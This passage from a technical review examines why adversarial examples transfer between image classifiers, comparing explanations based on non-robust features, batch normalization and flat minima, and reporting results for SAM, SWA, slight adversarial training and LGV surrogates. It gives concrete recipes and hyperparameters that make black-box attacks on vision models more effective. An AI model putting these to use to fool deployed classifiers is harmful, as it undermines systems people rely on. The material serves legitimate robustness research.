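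Theoretical models also differ on whether networks learn robust or non-robust features first. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses networks trained on idealized structured data, where they learn non-robust features first. Even under adversarial training, the network partly learns the non-robust features before the robust ones overtake them. The order seems to depend on how strongly and how often each kind of feature appears in the data.

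The timing is a problem too. *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) reports how often PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM, fooled a network at different stages of its training. Its success rate rose at first and then stayed fairly constant. This fits the claim that non-robust features arrive after the very start, but suggests that they arrive early and that the network does not rely on them much more later. However, transfer on CIFAR-10 can start to decline a third of the way through training or later. The success rate is a blunt measure, because a network could replace mildly brittle features with very brittle ones and remain just as easy to attack directly.

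### The role of batch normalization

Batch normalization is a standard component of image networks. It rescales the signals inside the network so that each has a mean of zero and a variance of one over the current batch of images. This makes training faster and the finished network more accurate. According to Benz and colleagues, much of the added accuracy comes from non-robust features.

On CIFAR-10, adding batch normalization to a ResNet50 raised its ordinary accuracy from 92.15% to 95.60% but lowered its robust accuracy from 29.24% to 9.15%. On ImageNet, ordinary accuracy rose from 71.60% to 76.54% and robust accuracy fell from 28.00% to 19.50%. Three other normalization methods also reduced robustness. By comparison, network width, depth, optimizer and weight decay strength had little effect on LIGS.

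The artificial training sets gave a starker result. Without batch normalization, a ResNet18 trained on a set with only non-robust features stayed at 10% accuracy, the level of guessing. With batch normalization, it began to learn after about 25 epochs. On the set where robust and non-robust features indicated different classes, the network without batch normalization followed the robust features throughout training. This is a little like Nitin's second pathway, in that some training choices keep the network from ever learning non-robust features.

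One possible reason is that many non-robust features are faint, fine-grained patterns. AIhub's *high frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes an experiment in which a network with batch normalization made much more use of high-frequency content, the fine detail in an image. The article suggests that normalization may help by scaling up this content, which usually has very small pixel values. Benz and colleagues note that other researchers had found that networks learn low-frequency content before high-frequency content. If non-robust features are mostly fine detail, that order would match the one in Benz and colleagues' own experiments.

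If non-robust features make a surrogate worse, removing batch normalization should make it better. The table gives success rates (%) on ImageNet for I-FGSM with three ResNet50 surrogates, the last of which was adversarially trained.

| Target | With batch norm | Without batch norm | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 80.1 | 94.3 | 98.6 |
| VGG19 | 71.6 | 87.0 | 94.6 |
| ResNet152 | 86.2 | 95.5 | 98.3 |
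| MobileNetV2 | 73.4 | 94.4 | 98.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 34.2 | 72.1 | 96.5 |

Training the surrogate without batch normalization raises the average over these five targets from 69.1% to 88.7%, even though that surrogate is about five points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the same change raises a ResNet18 surrogate's average over six targets from 71.4% to 89.6%. The adversarially trained surrogate does best in the table, as the hypothesis predicts for a network that has learned to ignore non-robust features. However, the surrogate without batch normalization does slightly better with DI-FGSM, an attack that randomly resizes the image between steps.

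These gains are large, and Benz and colleagues predicted them from the hypothesis. But removing batch normalization also makes the loss smoother with respect to the image. On CIFAR-10, the single-step attack FGSM at 4/255 left a VGG16 with 51.28% accuracy if it had batch normalization and 23.26% if it did not, so the normalized network looked more robust. Benz and colleagues attribute this reversal to the normalized network's less linear loss, which makes a single gradient a poor guide to a large step. A gradient that changes so quickly could also make a network a poor surrogate, whichever features it uses.

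A test closer to early stopping would measure transfer after each epoch in a surrogate without batch normalization. If late non-robust features cause the decline in transfer, transfer from this surrogate should fall little by the end of training.

### Why fewer non-robust features would help

The hypothesis seems to contradict the work it builds on. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that attacks transfer because models share non-robust features, so attacks made on a surrogate with fewer of these features should transfer less well. Defenders of the hypothesis have two compatible replies.

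Brittleness comes in degrees, which is why the word "very" matters in the subtitle of Zhang and colleagues' paper, *Very Non-Robust Features Harm Adversarial Transferability*. Moderately brittle features can be easy to attack and still common to many networks. Extremely brittle features may be even easier to attack but depend on details that differ from one network to the next.

Such features could spoil an attack. In a made-up example, the surrogate's gradient at each pixel is the sum of two parts, one of size 1 from a feature that the target shares and one of size 3 from a very brittle feature that it does not. Each part is positive or negative at random. I-FGSM uses only the sign of the sum, which always matches the sign of the larger, brittle part. About half of its steps therefore push the shared feature in the wrong direction, and the attack has little effect on the target. Without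 the brittle feature, every step would push the shared feature in the right direction.

The example assumes that the most brittle features are the least shared, and Benz and colleagues have some evidence for this. They altered images of one class until a network's internal activations (the values in its second-to-last layer) matched those for an image of another class, and then showed the altered images to other networks. When the activations came from a VGG16 without normalization, four normalized versions of the network recognized the intended class 66% to 79% of the time. When they came from the version with batch normalization, the other four versions did so 46% to 59% of the time. Among adversarially trained versions, the range for batch normalization was 79% to 85%.

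So networks that seem to rely on more robust features also have features that other networks recognize more readily. But Benz and colleagues set no limit on how far the images could change, so matching a robust network's activations may produce a visible object of the new class, which any good classifier would recognize. An attacker limited to changes of 4/255 can't do that. The experiment also doesn't directly compare mildly brittle features with very brittle ones.

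Robust and non-robust features are also not fully separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes a classifier trained on data in which only non-robust features were useful. The classifier still did much better than chance on test images in which only robust features were useful. Some non-robust features must therefore be entangled with robust ones, and it is plausible that perturbing these non-robust features would affect many kinds of network.

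The other reply is that an attacker with a large enough budget can change robust features too. In an online discussion of the original paper, its first author, posting as andrew_ilyas, made the same point, writing that robust classifiers do much worse against perturbations that are somewhat larger but still imperceptible.

The perturbation budgets in these experiments are large enough to allow this. Benz and colleagues measure robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of length at most 0.25, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes and pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values in an image by 4/255 has a length of about 0.87, and one that changes them by 16/255 has a length of about 3.5. An ordinary transfer attack can therefore probably change many features that count as robust at 0.25, so an early checkpoint can be mostly robust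 in this sense and still have features the attacker can change.

### Predictions for networks with one kind of feature

Training sets that contain mainly one kind of feature allow a more direct test of the hypothesis. Ilyas and colleagues built a robust set by taking an adversarially trained network and adjusting unrelated images until its internal activations matched those for the original training images. Only features that the robust network uses should then predict the label. Their relabelled adversarial images serve as the non-robust counterpart. Gubri and colleagues spell out what the hypothesis implies as a surrogate goes from an early checkpoint to the end of training:

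| Surrogate's training data | Target's training data | Predicted change in transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly robust features | Ordinary | Falls |
| Mainly non-robust features | Ordinary | Rises |
| Ordinary | Mainly robust features | Falls |
| Ordinary | Mainly non-robust features | Rises |

Plotted together, the first two curves should cross in an X. The last two follow from how the surrogate changes during training, since it should most resemble a robust-feature target early in training and a non-robust-feature target at the end.

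A defender could dispute the first prediction, because a surrogate with almost no non-robust features to learn late in training has no obvious reason to get worse. Its transfer might level off instead. The second prediction depends on how free the data are of robust features. Ilyas and colleagues also made a "non-robust" set by matching the activations of a standard network, and Benz and colleagues point out that it contains both kinds of feature, because nothing limited the size of the changes. A surrogate trained on that set could learn its robust features first, like any other surrogate.

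The idea that brittleness comes in degrees further weakens the second prediction. Even on purely non-robust data, a network might learn the mildly brittle features first and the very brittle ones later, and an early checkpoint would then still be the better surrogate. So the idea that removes the apparent contradiction with Ilyas and colleagues also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The fourth prediction is harder to avoid. If an ordinary surrogate spends its late epochs learning non-robust features, its attacks on a target that has little besides those features to rely on should improve, or at least not get worse.

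## The case for flat minima

Gubri and colleagues attribute the late decline in transfer to where training ends up in the loss landscape. They show that transfer and weight-space sharpness both change abruptly when the learning rate drops. They also train surrogates with methods that keep sharpness low, and these surrogates transfer much better.

### Moving the learning-rate drop

On CIFAR-10, the best surrogate for every target comes from just after the learning rate first drops, at epoch 50. This could be a coincidence, since a network might need about fifty epochs to become a good surrogate whatever the learning rate schedule. To test this, Gubri and colleagues trained five ResNet-50 surrogates for 150 epochs, each with a single drop in the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. They then attacked the targets with checkpoints from throughout each run.

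Transfer jumped just after the drop in all five runs. The peaks were similar for the four later drops and smaller for the drop at epoch 25, probably because the network was still in its initial, rapid phase of learning. A sixth surrogate stayed at 0.1 throughout, and its transfer rose at first and then levelled off, with no peak. The same pattern appeared for each target separately.

When a surrogate is at its best depends on when the learning rate drops, not on the number of epochs alone. Moving the drop from epoch 50 to epoch 125 moves the peak by 75 epochs. Long training alone does not spoil a surrogate, because the one trained at the constant rate did not get noticeably worse over 150 epochs. The decline seems to need a low learning rate too.

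This fits poorly with the simplest version of the feature-order hypothesis, in which a network learns brittle features once it has trained for long enough. A defender could reply that a high learning rate keeps the network from learning brittle features until the rate drops. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) offers some support for this effect of a high learning rate, citing earlier findings that high learning rates delay memorization and that large steps can favour features that generalize better. But if the drop mainly led the network to learn brittle features, transfer should get worse, and at first it gets much better.

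Part of the jump in transfer may simply come from higher accuracy. A drop in the learning rate usually makes a network more accurate, and attacks made on a surrogate that has learned the task better may transfer better. Higher accuracy can't explain the later decline, because accuracy keeps rising while transfer falls.

### Sharpness during training

Gubri and colleagues also measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the Hessian trace after every epoch of the standard run, using 1,000 random training images. Both fell abruptly after each drop in the learning rate, just as transfer peaked, then climbed slowly while transfer declined.

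They explain this by picturing the loss as a valley. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce from one side to the other, well above the floor. After the learning rate drops, the weights descend, and the surrogate transfers best soon afterwards. With further training the loss keeps falling, but the weights settle into a deep, narrow pit in the floor, and they attribute poor transfer to such pits.

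A valley with a single weight shows why the learning rate matters. Let the loss be $\tfrac12 c w^2$, where $c$ is the curvature. The gradient is $cw$, so one step of gradient descent moves the weight from $w$ to

$$w-\eta c w=(1-\eta c)\,w.$$

If the curvature is 19 and the learning rate is 0.1, each step multiplies $w$ by −0.9, so the weight jumps to the opposite slope, nearly as high up as before. At a rate of 0.01, each step multiplies $w$ by 0.81, and the weight moves steadily down the slope it is already on. In real training, the random choice of images in each batch keeps pushing the weights around, so the bouncing at a high rate never dies out.

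To check for bouncing in a real network, Gubri and colleagues used a measurement from *Cockpit* (2021), a tool for monitoring training. It fits a quadratic curve to the loss along each update and computes a number, $\alpha$, which is about zero if the update ends at the lowest point along its direction and positive if it overshoots. They computed $\alpha$ at every fourth update during the five epochs before and the five epochs after the first drop. It was higher before the drop, with a p-value below $2.2\times10^{-16}$. The evidence for the second drop was much weaker (p = 0.004) but still met their threshold of 0.005. With nearly 500 measurements in each group, even a small difference can produce a tiny p-value, so the test shows that the weights overshoot less after the drop but not how much less.

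Later theory supports this part of the account. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) models the loss landscape as a valley with a river along its floor. At a high learning rate, SGD bounces between the hillsides but moves quickly downstream. Lowering the rate damps the bouncing and brings the weights close to the river. This could explain why transfer jumps after the learning rate drops, but not why transfer later declines.

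### Why sharpness climbs again

The slow climb in sharpness probably follows from the same formula. If the curvature is greater than $2/\eta$, the factor $1-\eta c$ is below −1, and each step takes the weight further from the floor. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent therefore cannot stay in a valley with curvature above 20. At 0.01 the limit is 200, and at 0.001 it is 2,000. Each drop in the rate lets the weights settle in valleys that were too narrow before.

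Training also tends to move the weights into sharper regions of the loss when the learning rate allows it. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) describes progressive sharpening, an established result for plain gradient descent in which the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hovers there. Surrogate training uses random batches and momentum, so the exact limit will differ, but a lower learning rate should still allow sharper solutions.

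Rofin and colleagues argue that lowering the learning rate makes language models sharper, which seems to contradict the finding that sharpness falls after the learning rate drops. Both can be true if the weights first descend from the valley walls within about an epoch, which lowers the measured sharpness, and then move into narrower regions over many epochs.

Rofin and colleagues study a problem in language models that resembles the decline in transfer as surrogates train for longer. A language model that has trained for longer is better at its original task, but can lose more of its general abilities when it is later trained to follow instructions. They attribute the greater loss to the sharpness that builds up as the learning rate falls.

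None of this shows that sharpness causes the decline in transfer, because lowering the learning rate also changes many other things. A stronger test is to reduce sharpness in some other way and see whether transfer improves.

### Averaging the weights of one run

Stochastic weight averaging, or SWA, reduces sharpness without aiming for it directly. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, start from a network that has finished or nearly finished training. They keep training it at a learning rate that is either constant and high or repeatedly falls and jumps back up. At a constant rate, they save the weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ after each epoch, and the final network uses their mean:

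$$w_{\text{SWA}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i.$$

The averaged network has never processed images, so its batch normalization layers lack the correct means and variances. Computing them takes one extra pass over the training images. The method otherwise adds almost no overhead.

Izmailov and colleagues found that ordinary SGD tends to stop near the edge of a broad, flat region, where the loss rises steeply on one side, and that averaging the weights from several checkpoints gives a point closer to the middle. Their explanation draws on earlier work showing that, under simplifying assumptions, SGD with a constant learning rate behaves like random sampling from a bell-shaped distribution around the minimum. With millions of weights, nearly all samples lie at about the same distance from the centre, as if on the surface of a sphere, and their average lies inside it. If the samples were independent,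 the average of 25 of them would be about one-fifth as far from the centre as each sample. Successive checkpoints are not independent, so averaging them reduces the distance by less.

The original argument for flat minima was about ordinary accuracy on new images. The loss surface for new images is similar to the one for training images but slightly shifted, so a point in the middle of a flat region should still have a low loss after the shift, while a point at the edge might not. A similar argument could apply to transfer, because a separately trained target also has a similar but not identical loss surface.

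SWA improved transfer only slightly in experiments by Gubri and colleagues. With perturbations of up to 4/255, it raised a ResNet-50 surrogate's success rate from 17.81% to 20.83% on ImageNet and from 56.06% to 60.26% on CIFAR-10. Early stopping gave 19.97% and 70.16%, so SWA was slightly better on ImageNet and much worse on CIFAR-10.

### Why weight averaging helps less

Gubri and colleagues' explanation is that SWA cannot leave the basin that SGD has already reached. Two networks are in the same basin if no barrier of high loss separates them on the straight line between their weights,

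$$w(a)=(1-a)\,w_1+a\,w_2,\qquad 0\le a\le1.$$

In *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022) found no loss barrier along the straight line between the SGD and SWA solutions. They found a high barrier between the SGD solution and a network trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), even though all three started from the same weights. Averaging finds a better point within the basin that SGD has already reached. If some basins hold better surrogates than others, a method that can reach a different basin could improve the surrogate more.

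The basin is probably not the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, the early checkpoint is probably in the same basin as the weights that SWA averages, because it comes from the same run, after the first drop in the learning rate. It still beats their average by about ten points, so the basin seems to contain a better surrogate than the averaged weights.

The choice of checkpoints may be to blame. Gubri and colleagues averaged weights from the last quarter of the ordinary run, when the learning rate had fallen to 0.001. By then the weights were moving very little between epochs and had already left the region where transfer is best. Izmailov and colleagues designed SWA for a high or repeatedly raised learning rate, which makes the checkpoints more varied. Gubri and colleagues also used their method LGV to collect weights at a high learning rate after normal training, then averaged those weights.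 The resulting model's success rate averaged 38.7% across the ten ImageNet targets, nearly twice the figure for the average of late checkpoints.

Sharpness measurements are also a reason to doubt that a low Hessian eigenvalue is enough. The table gives the median largest eigenvalue for two tasks that Kaddour and colleagues studied: classifying CIFAR-100 images with a wide ResNet and summarizing code with a graph network.

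| Training method | CIFAR-100 | Code summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 673 | 16.65 |
| SWA | 265 | 16.79 |
| SAM | 237 | 11.31 |
| SAM with averaging | 117 | 9.96 |

Measured by the largest eigenvalue, SWA is nearly as flat as SAM on CIFAR-100. If the same holds for the transfer surrogates, this measure cannot explain why SAM improves transfer so much more than SWA does. But the networks and datasets are different, and nobody measured transfer from the networks in the table. The second column also shows that averaging does not always reduce sharpness.

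### How sharpness-aware minimization works

SAM seeks flat minima directly by minimizing the highest training loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. Foret and colleagues motivated it with a theorem that bounds a network's loss on new data by this maximum plus a term that depends on the size of the weights. The theorem applies to ordinary images and does not cover attacks.

Finding the exact worst point in a neighbourhood with millions of dimensions would take far too long, so each SAM update uses an approximation with two steps:

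$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_w L(w)}{\|\nabla_w L(w)\|_2},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla_w L(w+\hat v).$$

The first step moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction where the loss rises fastest. The second step computes the gradient at that point but applies it to the original weights. Each update needs two gradients instead of one, so training takes about twice as much computation.

Suppose a single weight sits in a narrow pit with loss $50w^2$, where the gradient is $100w$. The weight is at 0.01, the learning rate is 0.01 and SAM's $\rho$ is 0.05. Ordinary gradient descent computes a gradient of 1 and moves the weight by 0.01, to the bottom of the pit. SAM instead computes the gradient uphill, at $0.01+0.05=0.06$, where it is 6, and moves the original weight by $0.01\times6=0.06$, from 0.01 to −0.05. On the next update, it computes a gradient of −10 at −0.10 and moves the weight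 to 0.05. From then on the weight jumps back and forth between −0.05 and 0.05. If the pit is narrower than this range, the weight leaves it.

In a broad valley with loss $0.5w^2$, the gradient is only $w$. Starting again from 0.01, the gradient at SAM's uphill point is 0.06, so the weight moves by 0.0006, to 0.0094. The weight keeps moving towards the bottom in small steps and ends up within about 0.0003 of it. SAM can therefore stay in a broad valley but not in a narrow pit, even if the pit is deeper.

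With its usual radius of 0.05, SAM already produces a much better surrogate than SGD. On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues report a success rate of 77.3%, compared with 56.6% for the fully trained SGD surrogate and 67.7% for its best checkpoint. On ImageNet, a smaller ResNet-18 surrogate reached 18.7% with SAM, compared with 13.3% for SGD at the end of training, 14.5% for the best SGD checkpoint and 15.2% for SWA.

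### Larger neighbourhoods

Foret and colleagues found $\rho=0.05$ to be a good default for accuracy, and Kaddour and colleagues tried values up to 0.2 for the same purpose. Gubri and colleagues chose $\rho$ for transfer, using separate images and targets, as they did for the early checkpoint. The radius they chose was larger, and they call SAM with this radius l-SAM.

They give the chosen value as 0.3 in the main text of their paper and 0.4 in its appendix. Gubri uses 0.4 in the thesis. The difference hardly matters, as the thesis results for a ResNet-50 surrogate on CIFAR-10 show:

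| Radius $\rho$ | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (SGD) | 56.6 |
| 0.05 | 79.7 |
| 0.1 | 83.1 |
| 0.2 | 81.1 |
| 0.3 | 85.4 |
| 0.4 | 85.9 |
| 0.5 | 85.1 |
| 0.6 | 80.4 |
| 0.7 | 80.9 |
| 0.8 | 64.2 |
| 1.0 | 64.4 |

On the separate targets used to choose the radius, the rates for 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 differed by at most 0.04 points. The dip at 0.2 suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly noise. An attacker does not need to tune the radius carefully, and even the worst value in the table beats SGD.

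Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from using SAM at all. Switching from SGD to SAM with the usual radius adds 23 points, and raising the radius to 0.4 adds another 6. The gain on ImageNet is harder to divide this way because Gubri lacked the computing resources to train a ResNet-50 there with the usual radius.

A larger neighbourhood keeps SAM out of wider pits. In the example above, a radius of 0.4 would send the weight back and forth between −0.4 and 0.4, so a pit would have to be eight times as wide to hold it. Gubri and colleagues, citing Kaddour and colleagues, add that different radii lead SAM to different basins. Beyond some size, though, a neighbourhood probably contains so many high-loss points that SAM has trouble fitting the training data, which may be why transfer drops at a radius of 0.8.

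The radius is the total length of the change across all the weights, so even 0.4 is small. Spread evenly over the roughly 25 million weights of a ResNet-50, it would move each one by about 0.00008.

The best radius for transfer differs from the best radius for accuracy. On ImageNet, l-SAM surrogates are slightly less accurate on clean images than SGD surrogates, so higher accuracy does not explain their better transfer.

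### Variants of SAM

Gubri and colleagues tried several variants, and all of them transferred better with a larger radius than their usual one.

*ASAM* (2021) introduced a neighbourhood whose shape adjusts to the size of the weights, so that large weights may move further than small ones. Plain sharpness depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. In many networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes how much the loss rises when the weights move by a fixed distance. ASAM's radius is on a different scale, and the recommended values are about ten times larger.

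GSAM splits one of SAM's two gradients into components and uses only part of it in the final step. AGSAM combines GSAM with ASAM's adjusted neighbourhood. In Gubri's comparison on CIFAR-10, ASAM reached 86.2%, l-SAM 85.9%, AGSAM 84.6% and GSAM 83.5%, though ASAM beat l-SAM on only four of the nine targets. These differences are small, so the choice of variant seems to matter much less than using SAM instead of SGD.

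LookSAM saves computation by recomputing the uphill direction only every fifth update. It was unstable early in training, so Gubri and colleagues used full SAM for the first three epochs. Training then takes about 1.2 times as much computation as SGD.

### Comparison of training methods

The next table gives average success rates (%) for ResNet-50 surrogates against ten targets, with perturbations of up to 4/255. Compute is relative to a full SGD run. The CIFAR-10 averages include a tenth target, ConvMixer, so they differ slightly from the nine-target averages given earlier.

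| Surrogate training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet cost | CIFAR-10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, finished | 17.81 | 56.06 | 1 | 1 |
| SGD, early stopping | 19.97 | 70.16 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| SWA | 20.83 | 60.26 | 1 | 1 |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.74 | 62.45 | 4 | 8 |
| l-SAM | 48.75 | 85.50 | 2 | 2 |
| l-AGSAM | 53.14 | 85.72 | 2 | 2 |
| l-LookSAM | 34.92 | 77.49 | 1.23 | 1.22 |

l-SAM beats early stopping by 29 points on ImageNet and 15 on CIFAR-10. The extra computation is unlikely to be the reason. Giving SGD twice as many epochs would match the cost of l-SAM, but SGD surrogates tend to get worse with more training at a low learning rate. Where computation is limited, l-LookSAM still beats early stopping on both datasets, for about a fifth more than the cost of a full SGD run.

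The main alternative to l-SAM in the table is slight adversarial training, which Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon proposed in 2021. It trains the network on images with tiny adversarial perturbations, which should make it rely less on the most brittle features. On ImageNet, the perturbations have a length of at most 0.1, roughly one-sixtieth of the longest perturbation that a budget of 4/255 allows. Computing them takes three extra gradients per update on ImageNet and seven on CIFAR-10, which is why the method needs so much compute.

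On ImageNet, l-SAM and slight adversarial training have almost the same average but do well against different targets:

| ImageNet target | SGD, finished | l-SAM | Slight adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.5 | 85.7 | 76.3 |
| WideResNet-50 | 27.1 | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| VGG19 | 16.2 | 58.2 | 48.1 |
| DenseNet-201 | 16.4 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 8.0 | 20.5 | 40.8 |
| ViT-B-16 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 17.4 |
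| Swin-S | 3.3 | 8.2 | 16.8 |

l-SAM does better against other ResNets and VGG19. Slight adversarial training does better against Inception-v3 and the two vision transformers, which resemble a ResNet-50 much less. The perturbation budget matters too. Averaged over all ten targets, l-SAM leads by 25.2% to 17.9% at 2/255 but trails by 69.0% to 76.6% at 8/255. A possible reason is that a slightly robust surrogate leads the attack to patterns that more kinds of network share but that take a larger perturbation to change.

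A flat surrogate transfers much better than an ordinary one, but mostly to networks that are fairly similar to it. Slight adversarial training succeeds on ImageNet, though it is unclear whether this is due to robust features or flatness. Springer and colleagues designed it to give the surrogate more robust features, but Gubri and colleagues point to earlier work showing that adversarially trained networks are also flatter than ordinary ones, so it may help by reducing sharpness.

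### Flat surrogates at the end of training

If sharp minima cause the decline in transfer, a flat surrogate should not need early stopping, and Gubri confirmed this. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, transfer from SAM and l-SAM surrogates rose until the last epoch or levelled off, while transfer from SGD surrogates declined.

This is probably the best evidence for the flat-minima explanation. The SAM surrogates followed the same learning-rate schedule as the SGD surrogates for the same number of epochs, so a long period at a low learning rate is not enough to cause the decline. The decline must also depend on something that SAM changes, which may or may not be sharpness. Not every way of constraining the weights helps, since stronger weight decay did not improve transfer from a ResNet-50.

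Gubri and colleagues report Hessian measurements for the standard surrogate but not for the SAM surrogates. It is reasonable to infer that l-SAM surrogates are flatter, based on how SAM works and on measurements of other networks. But without the values, we can't check whether the flattest surrogates also transfer best.

Independent evidence on SAM comes from Crawford and colleagues, who studied "adversarial bugs" that exploit one particular set of weights. They found that SAM training sharply reduced the share of highly non-transferable examples, which fits the idea that sharp solutions contain peculiarities that other networks lack. They measured the transferability of individual examples rather than average success rates.

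Other researchers have since used weight-space flatness in attacks. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2024) adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack to make the loss flatter around them. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) uses SAM to train surrogates for models that process computer code.

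In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), by contrast, flatness refers to the loss around the perturbed image. An attacker can look for images in flat regions on any surrogate, even one whose weights are at a sharp minimum. Gubri and colleagues found that RAP, an attack of this type, worked better with an l-SAM surrogate than with an SGD one, which suggests that flatness around the image and flatness in the weights help in different ways.

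Using SAM for only part of the run would test the account more directly. If the damage happens while the weights settle after the learning rate drops, switching from SGD to SAM at the drop should preserve most of the gain, while using SAM throughout the high-rate phase and then switching to SGD should lose much of it. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* makes the first prediction plausible. It reports that, in language models, applying SAM only while the learning rate falls keeps much of its benefit against forgetting and takes substantially less compute. Gubri and colleagues used SAM from the first epoch, so their results cannot show which phase of training matters.

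## Collecting weights at a high learning rate

SAM requires training a new surrogate from the start. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) improves an already trained network instead, which takes much less computation. The attacker trains the network for a few more epochs at a high, constant learning rate, saves its weights along the way, and attacks all the saved copies in turn. LGV stands for large geometric vicinity, the wide region of weights around the starting network. The saved networks are generally worse surrogates than the original individually, but far better as a set.

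### The procedure

The starting networks are ResNet-50s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet for 130 epochs. Their learning rate began at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 30 epochs, so it ended at 0.00001. Gubri and colleagues raise it 5,000-fold, to 0.05, and keep it there for ten epochs. They save the weights four times per epoch, or about once every 1,250 updates, which gives 40 sets, $w_1,\dots,w_{40}$.

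The attack is I-FGSM, except that it shuffles the 40 sets of weights and computes the gradient for each step on the next set. With 50 steps, it uses ten sets twice and the other 30 once. Each step still needs only one gradient, so the attack takes no more computation than one on a single network.

The extra training takes about 7.7% as much computation as the original 130 epochs. Five extra epochs work nearly as well against most targets, and saving two sets of weights per epoch instead of four is only slightly worse. An attacker with room for only one network can average the weights, as in SWA, and use this LGV average, $\bar w$, like any other surrogate.

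### Why a high rate moves the weights so far

The highest curvature at which plain gradient descent can settle, $2/\eta$, is 200,000 at the final rate of the original training, so the network can stop almost anywhere. At 0.05 the limit is 40, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the starting networks averages 558. Along that direction, one step multiplies the distance from the valley floor by

$$1-0.05\times558=-26.9,$$

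which throws the weights onto the opposite slope, about 27 times as far from the floor. Momentum of 0.9, which this training uses, raises the limit to 76. That is still far below 558.

*Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (2022) tests this idea directly. The researchers trained a network at a learning rate of 0.001 for 20 epochs to bring it near a minimum, then switched to gradient descent on the full training set at either 0.001 or 0.01. At the higher rate, the weights changed course and moved to a different part of the loss landscape. They stayed on the new course even after the rate returned to 0.001. Random batch selection can't explain the change of course, because each update used the full training set. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) also links high learning rates to flat minima without relying on random batches.

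*Snapshot Ensembles* (2017) restarted finished networks at a high learning rate before LGV did, to get several accurate classifiers from one training run. It lowers the rate again before saving each network, so that every copy is at a minimum, whereas LGV saves its copies while the rate is still high.

In the LGV runs, the training loss jumped from 0.95 to 3.1 during the first extra epochs. Gubri and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights leave the original minimum. Accuracy on clean images also dropped, from 76.1% for the starting network to 72.2% for the LGV average and 70.8% for the 40 networks combined.

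It is less clear whether the weights also leave the original basin. Averaging 40 sets of weights would be unlikely to give a network with 72% accuracy if high-loss barriers separated them. Gubri and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line from the LGV average back to the starting network, and it looked flat for at least the first half. The weights may therefore have left a narrow minimum but stayed in the same broad basin.

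The high learning rate matters much more than the extra epochs. In his thesis, Gubri compares LGV with 40 sets of weights collected in the same way but without the high learning rate. Attacks using the low-rate weights succeeded 63.8% of the time against another ResNet-50, compared with 94.7% for LGV. The success rates were 21.4% and 65.0% against VGG19, and 6.5% and 26.2% against Inception v3.

Any learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 works well. Below 0.005 the gain shrinks quickly, perhaps because the saved networks are too similar to the original. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 1 cuts success against ResNet-50 from 95% to 9% and the surrogate's clean accuracy from 67% to 33%. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) reports a similar range for ordinary accuracy. In that paper, training that starts at moderately high rates finds a basin whose points are good for weight averaging, while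 higher rates lead to scattered minima and poorly learned features.

An attacker can use a higher learning rate than someone who needs an accurate classifier, because a surrogate only has to produce perturbations that transfer. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (2023) studied sets of networks fine-tuned from one pre-trained model and found that those which left the original basin lost much of their quality. LGV's loss of five points in accuracy would also be hard to justify in a classifier.

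### Results on ImageNet

Gubri and colleagues attacked eight targets with perturbations of up to 4/255, using 2,000 images that all eight classified correctly. The table gives success rates (%), averaged over three runs with different starting networks.

| Target | Starting network | With weight noise | LGV average | LGV average with noise | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.3 | 60.6 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
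| ResNet-152 | 29.6 | 40.5 | 63.9 | 71.7 | 85.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.8 | 39.9 | 62.1 | 69.9 | 83.7 |
| WideResNet-50 | 31.5 | 44.4 | 61.1 | 69.1 | 82.1 |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5 | 22.9 | 44.2 | 49.9 | 69.3 |
| VGG19 | 16.6 | 22.7 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 67.8 |
| Inception v1 | 10.4 | 13.9 | 31.5 | 34.9 | 58.1 |
| Inception v3 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 25.3 |

Weight noise adds a small random number to every weight, redrawn at each step of the attack. This crude way of sampling other plausible networks helps against every target and needs almost no training. Adding random noise to the image gradient instead doesn't help (46.4% against ResNet-50), so the gain doesn't come from randomness alone.

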